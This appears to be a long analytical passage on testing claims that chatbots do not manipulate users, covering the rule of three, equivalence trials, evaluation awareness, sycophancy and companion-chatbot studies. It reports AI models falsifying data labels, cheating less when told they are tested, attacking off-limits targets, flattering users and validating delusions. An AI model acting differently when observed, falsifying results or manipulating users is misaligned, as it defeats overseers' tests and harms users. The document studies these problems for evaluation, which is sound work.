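AI Watchdog and DISARM look like exceptions to this. Unlike a standing label, their warnings appeared during the conversation, concerned particular replies, and named the kind of pressure involved, which may be why they worked. The warnings were also new to the participants, who used the systems once, for about half an hour. People stop noticing repeated warnings, and neither experiment lasted long enough for that to happen.

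In both experiments, the protection also reduced the chatbot's influence even though participants rarely showed that they recognised the manipulation. Most AI Watchdog participants flagged nothing, yet those with the dismissable warning followed the chatbot less. With DISARM, people directly challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of messages and didn't push back at all in about 40%, but their beliefs moved much less. A developer who tests a warning by asking users whether they noticed any manipulation could therefore miss a real benefit. The developer could just as easily credit a warning that doesn't protect people, because the shoppers who recognised the assistant's manipulation and bought the product anyway would have passed the same test.

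The bank's cheapest option is a permanent line above the chat window saying that the assistant is an AI and may recommend the bank's own products. The bank should probably include it simply because it's honest. But experiments on labels of this kind mostly found little benefit, and the experiments that did find a benefit tested something else. To claim that the line protects customers like Ana, the bank would have to show it to a random half of them and compare what the two groups buy.

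## What a finding of no manipulation shows

If the bank reads 300 of its chatbot's conversations and finds no invented deadlines, appeals to guilt or undisclosed fees, it can truthfully report that it found no manipulation. It can't conclude that there is none, because a chatbot that manipulated one customer in 500 would still produce 300 clean conversations more than half the time. The test can only show that the rate of manipulation is probably below some level.

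### The rule of three

Let p be the true share of conversations that contain a manipulative cue. If the conversations are independent, each is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean conversations, the bound is 1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations.

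If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of a clean test would be less than one in twenty. The bound isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

The rule also assumes that the bank would notice every cue. If its LLM judge detects only 60% of the conversations that contain one, the test limits 0.6p rather than p, and the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6n), or 5/n.

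| Clean conversations | Bound if the judge catches every case | Bound if the judge catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

A detection rate of 60% is realistic, since SHIELD caught 59% of concerning replies.

Small tests leave a lot of room. ImpactBench, the benchmark with 809 criteria, gave each model six conversations per criterion. If they were independent, a model that passed all six could still fail 39% of the time. (At such small numbers, 3/n is too high, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

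It is easy to overstate how many independent observations a test contains. The bank might count 3,000 conversations of ten replies each as 30,000 replies. But if a chatbot that starts using guilt in a conversation tends to continue, the ten replies amount to little more than one observation, and the bound is closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 10,000. Running the same 300 prompts a hundred times each gives a precise result for those prompts but is a poor guide to how the chatbot will answer the next customer's question.

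A chatbot can also fail this test when the claim about it is true. If the real rate were 1 in 20,000, half of what the bank claims, a test of 30,000 conversations would find no failures only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the real rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000. The bank can plan for this by running a larger test that allows a few failures. With one failure in n conversations, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the bank would need about 47,000 conversations.

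The bank has to choose the size of the test beforehand, though. A chatbot that manipulates users in 1% of conversations has a 5% chance of passing a 300-conversation test. If the bank tests ten equally bad versions and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

A careful report would therefore give the number of conversations and how the bank selected them, the cues it looked for, the share of planted cues its judge caught, and the resulting bound. It would also list any earlier tests the chatbot failed.

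### What an average hides

The 1% bound is an average over everyone in the test. Suppose 2% of the bank's customers are unusually easy to pressure, perhaps because they have just lost a partner. A random sample of 100 customers has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). On average it will include two, and finding no manipulation in two conversations is still consistent with a manipulation rate of 78% in this group.

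Even if the bank found no manipulation in conversations with 20 vulnerable customers, the rate for this group could still be as high as about 14%, and the bank would need to sample about 1,000 customers at random to find those 20. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take 300 vulnerable customers, or 15,000 customers sampled at random.

Testers could instead recruit vulnerable people on purpose. This is much cheaper, but it is ethically problematic because the chatbot might harm them, and it works only for vulnerabilities that the testers have thought of. The concern is realistic, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice.

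### No significant difference is not no effect

Outcome claims have a similar problem. Suppose the bank randomly assigns customers to its chatbot or a neutral leaflet, measures how much each group's opinion of the fund changes, and finds no statistically significant difference. A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no real difference. Unsurprising data may mean that the chatbot and the leaflet have the same effect, or that the trial was too small to detect a difference.

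Belief shifts in the PUPPET dataset had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Researchers often divide a difference by the standard deviation to get a standardised effect, d. The number of people needed in each group to detect an effect is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a standardised effect of 0.35, or 7.7 points, this gives about 130 people per group.

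That trial would often miss a smaller effect. People in PUPPET moved by 3.3 points on average, and a trial with 130 people per group would miss a difference of that size about three times in four. Even if the two groups had identical averages, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5.3 to 5.3 points.

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The researcher first fixes a margin, such as 2 points, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The researcher then runs two tests, one against a difference of +2 or more and the other against a difference of −2 or less. If both tests reject those differences at the 5% level, the researcher can claim that the true difference lies within the margin. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2.

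If the true effect is zero, the number of people per group is roughly:

n = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ margin²

Here 1.645 is the one-sided 5% threshold. The other term is 1.28 rather than 0.84 because the trial can now fail in either direction, so the chance of failing in each direction can be only 10%.

| What the trial should do, with 80% power | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 7.7 points | 130 |
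| Show that the difference is within 5 points | 330 |
| Show that it is within 2 points | 2,070 |
| Show that it is within 1 point | 8,290 |

These equivalence figures are optimistic because they assume the chatbot has no effect. If it moved people by 1 point, showing that the effect was within 2 points would take about 6,000 people per group. But the bank only needs to show that its chatbot doesn't push people towards the fund, so it could drop one of the two tests. It would then need about 1,500 people per group, again assuming no effect.

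Differences in purchases are harder to measure precisely than differences in opinions. If 20% of the leaflet's readers buy the fund, a study needs about 27,000 people per group to show that the chatbot's customers buy it at the same rate, within 1 percentage point. A large bank could run this study with its own customers, but an independent designer probably couldn't.

An effect can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. If a very large trial found a shift of 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.3, the chatbot would almost certainly have some effect, but one smaller than the 2-point margin. The bank could still claim that the effect is within the margin, but not that the chatbot has no influence.

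Passing an equivalence test doesn't rule out large effects on small groups either. If the chatbot moved 2% of customers by 50 points and nobody else, the average shift would be 1 point, well within the margin.

### Who chooses the margin

Almost any chatbot passes if the margin is wide enough, so an analyst who picks the margin after seeing the data can decide the result. For example, if the 90% interval is −1 to 4.6 points, the chatbot fails with a margin of 2 points and passes with a margin of 5.

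*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts the criteria for how much risk is acceptable in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses the risks. The bank should likewise publish its margin, with the reasons for it, in a dated plan before it recruits anyone. Drug regulators expect something similar from companies that want to show a new treatment is no worse than an old one.

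The margin depends on how much influence people are willing to tolerate, so statistics can't determine it. One way to choose it is to estimate the harm it would allow. If a million customers use the chatbot, a rise of 1 percentage point in purchases means 10,000 extra people in the fund, and the cost of their fees can be calculated. Another way is to compare the margin with the effect of a system that is known to manipulate. The chatbot in the DISARM experiment moved unprotected people's beliefs by 15.3 points. A margin of 5 points would allow about a third of that effect, which seems far too much for a claim that a design prevents manipulation.

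The bank profits if those 10,000 customers buy, so it shouldn't choose the margin alone. A regulator or a consumer group would have less reason to choose a wide one, but would still need to hear from the bank about costs, since halving the margin quadruples the number of participants needed.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a chatbot behaves the same way with testers as with customers. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Most of the recent evidence comes from hacking, coding and research tasks rather than conversations with customers, but it is relevant to any test that relies on observing a model's behavior.

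OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, includes results from the outside evaluator Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the falsification rate with that prompt is 0.015%.

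This result is impressive if judged only by sample size. But across Apollo's tests, 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum included written reasoning that Astra might be under evaluation. Apollo also had only three days to test. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

OpenAI tried to make its test harder to recognize by replaying real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI systems, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new ending. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When another model was asked to pick the real ending from each pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from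 guessing.

Astra's replays produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer such flags. Those tasks therefore don't explain the improvement, although a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. This puts an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such flags in this kind of work, but the bound doesn't carry over to use with a bank's customers. In another test, Astra never attacked an off-limits target planted in a set of hacking problems. OpenAI's system card similarly cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

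Anthropic, another large developer, looks for signs that its models recognize tests, both in their internal states and in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores how far the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the readings link this awareness to a specific choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

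cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on Mythos's behaviour. That is a serious gap for anyone trying to interpret a clean test. If awareness makes a model more suspicious of the tester and more likely to refuse, it has a different meaning from a model that hides a habit of cheating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists, among the limitations of its assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

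*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured the effect for cheating on a task. When the prompt included an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used only one environment, which was an obvious trap, and being told about a test isn't the same as suspecting one. Still, the roughly fivefold drop in Fable 5.2's cheating is large enough to matter.

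Correcting the rule of three for this requires assuming that the chatbot recognises tests at random. Under that assumption, if it recognised 43% of the bank's 300 test conversations and behaved perfectly in all of those, the other 171 would be informative, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.75%. But the chatbot may be most likely to notice the crude temptations that testers write to provoke manipulation, which would make the most important conversations the least informative. If it recognises all of these temptations, running more such tests won't help.

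A test can also exaggerate the danger if a model misbehaves only because it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated hacking tests, and that it often considered whether the environment was simulated. That conclusion could explain the attacks, but the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before doing something they weren't allowed to do.

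The bank could copy both methods. It could replay real customer conversations, with permission, and have the chatbot generate only the last reply. It could also add a line announcing a test to a random half of its test prompts. If the announcement changes the number of guilt trips, the bank knows that its ordinary test results depend partly on whether the chatbot detects a test. If the number stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the results don't depend on this, because the chatbot may have recognised the other half as tests too.

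### Tests that don't measure the problem

A test can miss a chatbot's faults even if the chatbot doesn't recognise the test. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

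OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Results from automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The small number of users who received the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it.

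The detection rate for this fault was close to zero, so the rule-of-three bound, 3/(detection rate × n), was useless however many conversations OpenAI tested. The A/B test even made the fault look like a success, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and people often enjoy flattery.

The same kind of measure may have helped cause the problem, because the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough.

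The only warning came from some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand. They said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good.

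Those few testers had noticed something the numbers didn't measure. When a hunch and a metric disagree, it's worth checking whether the metric could have detected the problem. Not every hunch should stop a release, though, since experts will often dislike a harmless change in tone.

The bank can check with fairly little work whether its test would catch manipulation. It could write a system prompt that makes its chatbot use guilt trips or leave out fees, mix some of those conversations into the test, and count how many the judge or the human readers catch. If they miss most of the planted cases, a clean result for the real chatbot is weak evidence that it doesn't manipulate. This check covers only faults that someone has thought to plant, so the bank should also have people talk to the chatbot without a checklist.

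### Rare harm in real conversations

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can look for problems in far more conversations than any test could include. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for situations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. This category is broader than manipulation because it includes users who asked Claude to decide for them without any pressure from Claude.

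A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them.

A tester who read 300 randomly chosen conversations from this set would have had an 80% chance of finding no such case. Yet at the same rate, 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, would include about 76,000 cases.

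The average again hides large differences between topics. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A developer could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without making conversations about relationships any safer.

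The narrow confidence intervals in this study reflect only the number of conversations. The screening model kept almost 90% of the relevant ones, so correcting for those it missed would change the results only slightly. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe", so the severe rate could be off by much more than the width of the intervals. Because severe cases are rare, false alarms could also make up much of their total.

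The study also had no control group. Someone who tells Claude about a conspiracy may have believed it for years, and might believe it just as firmly without Claude, so Sharma and colleagues speak mostly of "potential". They did search for signs of actual harm, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

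Sharma and colleagues found no cases of distorted value judgements. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 500,000, but only for regret that people typed into the conversation. Sharma and colleagues don't apply it to distorted judgements in general, because someone whose judgement a chatbot has displaced may never realise it, and someone who does has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. If Ana comes to regret buying the fund, she will probably complain to her sister rather than to the chatbot. To find out, the bank would have to ask customers who used the chatbot some weeks later whether they still agree with their decisions, and ask the same of customers who had only read the leaflet.

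## Claims that influence does not build up over time

A single conversation may have no measurable effect on someone who goes on to have hundreds more. Some designers therefore claim that even if each reply influences the user a little, the effects don't add up over time. To test this, researchers have to separate drift in the user, drift in the system's behaviour, and change that would have happened anyway.

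A user's beliefs, feelings or habits can drift. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) discusses a severe form called "epistemic drift", in which someone gradually loses confidence in the reality they share with other people. A system can also drift, for example by discouraging a risky plan at the start of a conversation and going along with it two hundred messages later.

People also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In a trial reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day became less lonely over the week, but so did the control group. On four of the seven days, the chatbot users were less lonely than the control group right after their session, so the chatbot may have brought short-term relief.

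### The argument for arc-neutrality

The Reflective Architecture, a 2026 design for a companion chatbot that listens rather than advises, explicitly claims that the chatbot's influence does not build up over time. Its designer calls it "arc-neutral", meaning that it encodes no preferred emotional outcome for the user, such as growth, resolution or healing.

An obvious objection is that every reply influences the user. Suppose a man writes about his exhaustion and his garden, and the chatbot mostly reflects back the exhaustion. After some months he may see himself more gloomily, although the chatbot never offered an opinion. The designer accepts this, and thinks it may be the system's largest effect, but claims that the small pushes don't compound because nothing in the system's objective or memory encodes a target state for the person. The designer compares this to a random walk, which has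 no overall direction even though each step does.

Some features of the design support this aim. The system needs three entries before it interprets anything and records its interpretations only once a month, so it is slow to form a view of the user. It never tells the user these interpretations, since people tend to adapt to suggestions about who they are. It also doesn't drop a memory just because it is old, since someone who has stopped mentioning a loss may not have got over it.

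The designer makes three concessions:

- **The underlying model is biased.** Developers train language models towards supportiveness, so a reply about a bereavement tends to end on a hopeful note. Removing this takes active work.
- **The design has preferences about process.** It favours introspection over advice, and it assumes that introspection is worth the user's time. This is a view about how to live.
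- **There is an exception for suicide risk.** At a certain level of distress, the chatbot asks directly whether the user is thinking about self-harm, mentions human support and says that it can't provide what they need.

The designer calls arc-neutrality a default with one stated exception, and doesn't try to reconcile the two. The exception is surely right, but it means arc-neutrality isn't a structural claim. A later owner could add a second exception with a similar justification.

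The concession about training weakens the argument more. The steps in an unbiased random walk average zero, and a supportive bias shifts that average away from zero. The argument therefore depends on removing the bias almost completely.

The strongest objection the designer raises to their own argument is that the user listens and adapts, so what he says next depends on what the chatbot reflected. Through this feedback, even unbiased pushes might move him to a stable state that nobody chose. The designer admits that this would undo most of the argument.

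### What small pushes add up to

Suppose each reply moves a user's mood 1 point up or down at random. After n turns, the average change across users is still zero, but the standard deviation is √n and the average distance from the start is about 0.8 × √n. After 100 turns, a typical person has moved about 8 points, and about one in twenty has moved 20 points or more. Even a perfect random walk therefore moves most people away from where they started, though not all in the same direction.

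A fixed tilt of 0.2 points a turn, added to this random movement, shifts the average by 2 points after 10 turns and 20 points after 100. A 10-turn test could easily miss the tilt, because a typical person moves 2.5 points by chance in that time.

Feedback can be added by letting each turn amplify the user's current position by 5%:

next position = 1.05 × current position + random step

An early displacement of 1 point then grows to 1.05⁴⁰, or about 7 points, after 40 turns. This growth can't continue forever, because the displacement would exceed 130 points by turn 100. People may instead return towards their usual mood, which the same formula can represent with 0.95 in place of 1.05.

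| Steps of 1 point, after 40 turns | Average shift | Typical distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| No tilt or feedback | 0 | 5 |
| Tilt of 0.2 a turn | 8 | 9 |
| 5% amplification | 0 | 17 |
| 5% return towards the start | 0 | 2.5 |

The same unbiased replies leave a typical person either 2.5 or 17 points from where they started, depending on how people respond to them. An engineer can't tell which will happen by inspecting the chatbot. The step sizes are invented, but the argument for arc-neutrality holds only if the feedback is weak or pulls people back, and the design guarantees neither.

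A trial that compares only averages would miss the amplification. It should also compare the spread of people's changes in the chatbot and control groups, but this takes many more participants. If ordinary changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, as belief shifts did in the PUPPET dataset, about 20 people per group would be enough to detect a tilt that adds 20 points to the average change. The untilted random walk over 100 turns would raise the standard deviation only from 22 to about 24, and detecting that would take about 900 people per group. It may be easier to check whether people in the chatbot group move further in the direction they already leaned than people in the control group do.

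### A simulated chatbot with no target

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a chatbot that never tries to lead the user to a particular belief. The simulated user is unsure whether a statement is true, for example that vaccines are safe. Each round works as follows:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current confidence.
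2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply picks, or invents, whatever best supports what she just said.
4. She updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides the listener's odds by 1.5. Starting from 50%, she passes 99% confidence in one side once she has heard twelve more replies for it than against it.

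The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood. With a fully sycophantic one, half of them did, and the other half became sure of the truth, so average belief stayed near 50% even though almost everyone ended up certain. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced false certainty but didn't eliminate it. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic didn't eliminate it either.

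This shows that influence can build up even when a system has no target state. It doesn't show how often real people spiral, because the simulated user has no other source of information and the probabilities are somewhat arbitrary. Another mathematical model, in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), also has two stable beliefs, one of them delusional, but strong and authentic outside evidence can bring the user back. The Reflective Architecture isn't built to validate its users, but a chatbot that mostly returns what a person has said could create a similar loop.

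Stable end points can also appear in real language models without anyone designing them. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The conversations started out alike, but each model's settled into a characteristic region of content and style, even when the copies had no assigned sides. A human partner would probably disrupt this pattern, since people get bored and change the subject. Still, the result shows that the lack of a target in the design documents is weak evidence that conversations have no stable end point.

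### Turning the failure conditions into tests

The Reflective Architecture helpfully comes with a list of ways arc-neutrality could fail. Evaluators can measure each one if they have something to compare the result with.

| Stated failure | Measurement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Memory favours pleasant material | Plant equal numbers of pleasant and painful entries, matched for length and importance, and count the survivors after six months | Random deletion at the same overall rate |
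| Replies favour resolution over ambivalence | Send messages with one settled and one undecided feeling, and count which the reply picks up | The same messages with the order reversed |
| The system grows more confident about the user | Ask raters to score its private interpretations after 10, 50 and 200 entries | Records of equal length assembled from different people's entries |
| Turning points outrank continuity | Describe the same event as a change or as more of the same, and compare how much weight the memory gives it | Each event serves as its own control |

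The memory test has to run for a long time because small differences compound. If 95% of pleasant entries and 90% of painful ones survive each month, 54% and 28% remain after a year. A record that began evenly balanced would then be about two-thirds pleasant.

The control for confidence is necessary because a system that knows more about someone may be right to be more confident. A record combined from twenty strangers doesn't describe any one person. If confidence grows just as fast on that record as on a single user's record, the growth comes from the amount of text rather than from knowledge of the user.

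These tests examine only the replies and the memory. To find out what happens to users, somebody has to follow them.

### What long studies found

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the trial most often cited on extended use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people in the US to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral chatbot voice or an engaging one) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study. The rules excluded anyone who missed three days in a row, so the results describe people willing to keep talking to a chatbot.

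On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and people having a bad month may talk more.

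The trial also first measured dependence after a week of use, so any attachment that formed in the first few days became part of the baseline. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial is a poor guide to the effects on someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same nine groups. In the group with personal topics, 43% of conversations involved emotional support, compared with about 10% among people free to discuss anything. Emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to receive it.

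In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of the 2,028 participants finished, so dropout is much less of a worry. People rated the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants' sadness at the thought of parting from the chatbot nevertheless rose over the month. A developer who chose between versions after one session would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the relationship-seeking one.

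Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and classified 23% as showing signs of dependency, because they liked the chatbot less over time but wanted it more. That figure alone isn't very informative. Liking and wanting could each rise or fall, so random fluctuations would put about a quarter of people in each of the four resulting groups. The difference between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. If they also discussed emotional rather than political topics, it was about one more for every 11.

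Some trials have included people who used no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, but chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The trial had 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With about 90 people per group, a simple comparison would often miss effects smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and nobody ran an equivalence test.

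A subtler effect could well be that small. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to block the main AI services for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the block ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person.

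Overall, 80% of participants completed the final survey of the two-week period, with 86% completing it in the two-week group and 74% in the one-day group, which was paid much less. This gap could have biased the result. By a rough calculation, though, the extra people who left the one-day group would have needed to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed to explain the whole difference, which seems unlikely. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have reported the benefits they expected from a break.

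The result is a problem for arc-neutrality because most of these users turned to ChatGPT for practical tasks. Some said that during the ban they had asked friends or relatives for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A chatbot could reflect all of a person's feelings evenly and still make them lonelier by replacing those conversations. The effect was also larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, as one would expect if influence accumulates, but long-standing users may differ in other ways.

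Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found a change in the same direction in five studies with 3,075 participants. One study lasted three weeks and used a sample representative of the US population. By the end, users were almost as likely to take a personal problem to sycophantic AI as to their closest friends or relatives, and they were less satisfied with their contact with other people.

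Evidence over longer periods is observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them (37%) after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. People who used them for companionship at the start later used them more intensively. This looks like feedback between intensity and companionship use, but loneliness during the year could produce the same pattern.

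People who used chatbots more at follow-up also spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company. But they measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so users may have lost touch with friends first and turned to chatbots afterwards.

None of these studies tested a design that was claimed to be arc-neutral. A suitable trial might randomly assign people to the companion, to a private diary that takes the same time, or to neither, and follow them for six months. The diary would help separate the effect of the replies from the effect of daily introspection, which the designer admits to favouring. The researchers would also need to keep surveying people who quit, since they may be the ones who felt worse or no longer needed it.

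### When the system drifts

Even if a chatbot's first replies are well balanced, its later ones may not be. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. If the Reflective Architecture degraded in the same way, its suicide exception could fail in the long conversations that a listening companion encourages.

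Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The Decoder reported OpenAI's figure of more than 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. That single figure doesn't show whether reliability still falls as conversations go on. Testers would need to compare failure rates at, say, turns 10, 50 and 200, with equally difficult messages at each point.

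OpenAI later gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier context relevant to safety, and reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on its GPT-5.5 Instant model. Designers who leave out memory to prevent dependence may also be removing a safeguard.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's persona, the character it presents, changes during a conversation. The researchers recorded the internal activity of three open models when they played hundreds of characters and when they answered as ordinary assistants. They averaged the activity in each case and used the difference as a direction along which they could locate any later reply. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of topic, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing,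 but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

How far a reply lay from the assistant persona depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position relative to the persona, but only 10% of the change since its previous reply. The drift may therefore build up mostly through the user rather than within the model, as each reply encourages a more personal message, which draws a less typical reply. A test with a fixed script of user messages would break this loop and could miss the drift.

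In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) included a useful control for length. They copied long coding sessions at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. Answers were scored from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like they were. In one session tested on 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real material than after the filler.

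The change often appeared by the earliest measurement and then stayed roughly level, so it did not accumulate steadily. Material from unrelated sessions produced a similar shift, which suggests that the particular history did not cause it. A preference for Python is harmless, but the same method would work for testing a companion chatbot. For example, a tester could copy a conversation after 10, 50 and 200 turns, add the same message about suicide to each copy, and compare the replies.

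Both groups tested remedies. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and gave an example of the expected style. This restored the assistant persona in nearly all the models they tested, although results from placebo exchanges suggested that much of the benefit came from the interruption itself.

Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which measures how assistant-like a model's internal state is while it writes and pushes that measure back up whenever it falls below a set minimum. Capping cut two models' harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that deliberately asked for harmful characters, and it did not reduce the models' scores on tests of ability. For long conversations, they offered case studies instead, including one in which capping prevented a model from encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

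Neither remedy would make a companion arc-neutral, because both hold the model close to its usual assistant persona. That persona carries the supportive bias that the Reflective Architecture is meant to remove. If the bias moves users by 0.2 points a turn, even a perfectly stable chatbot will move them by 20 points in 100 turns.

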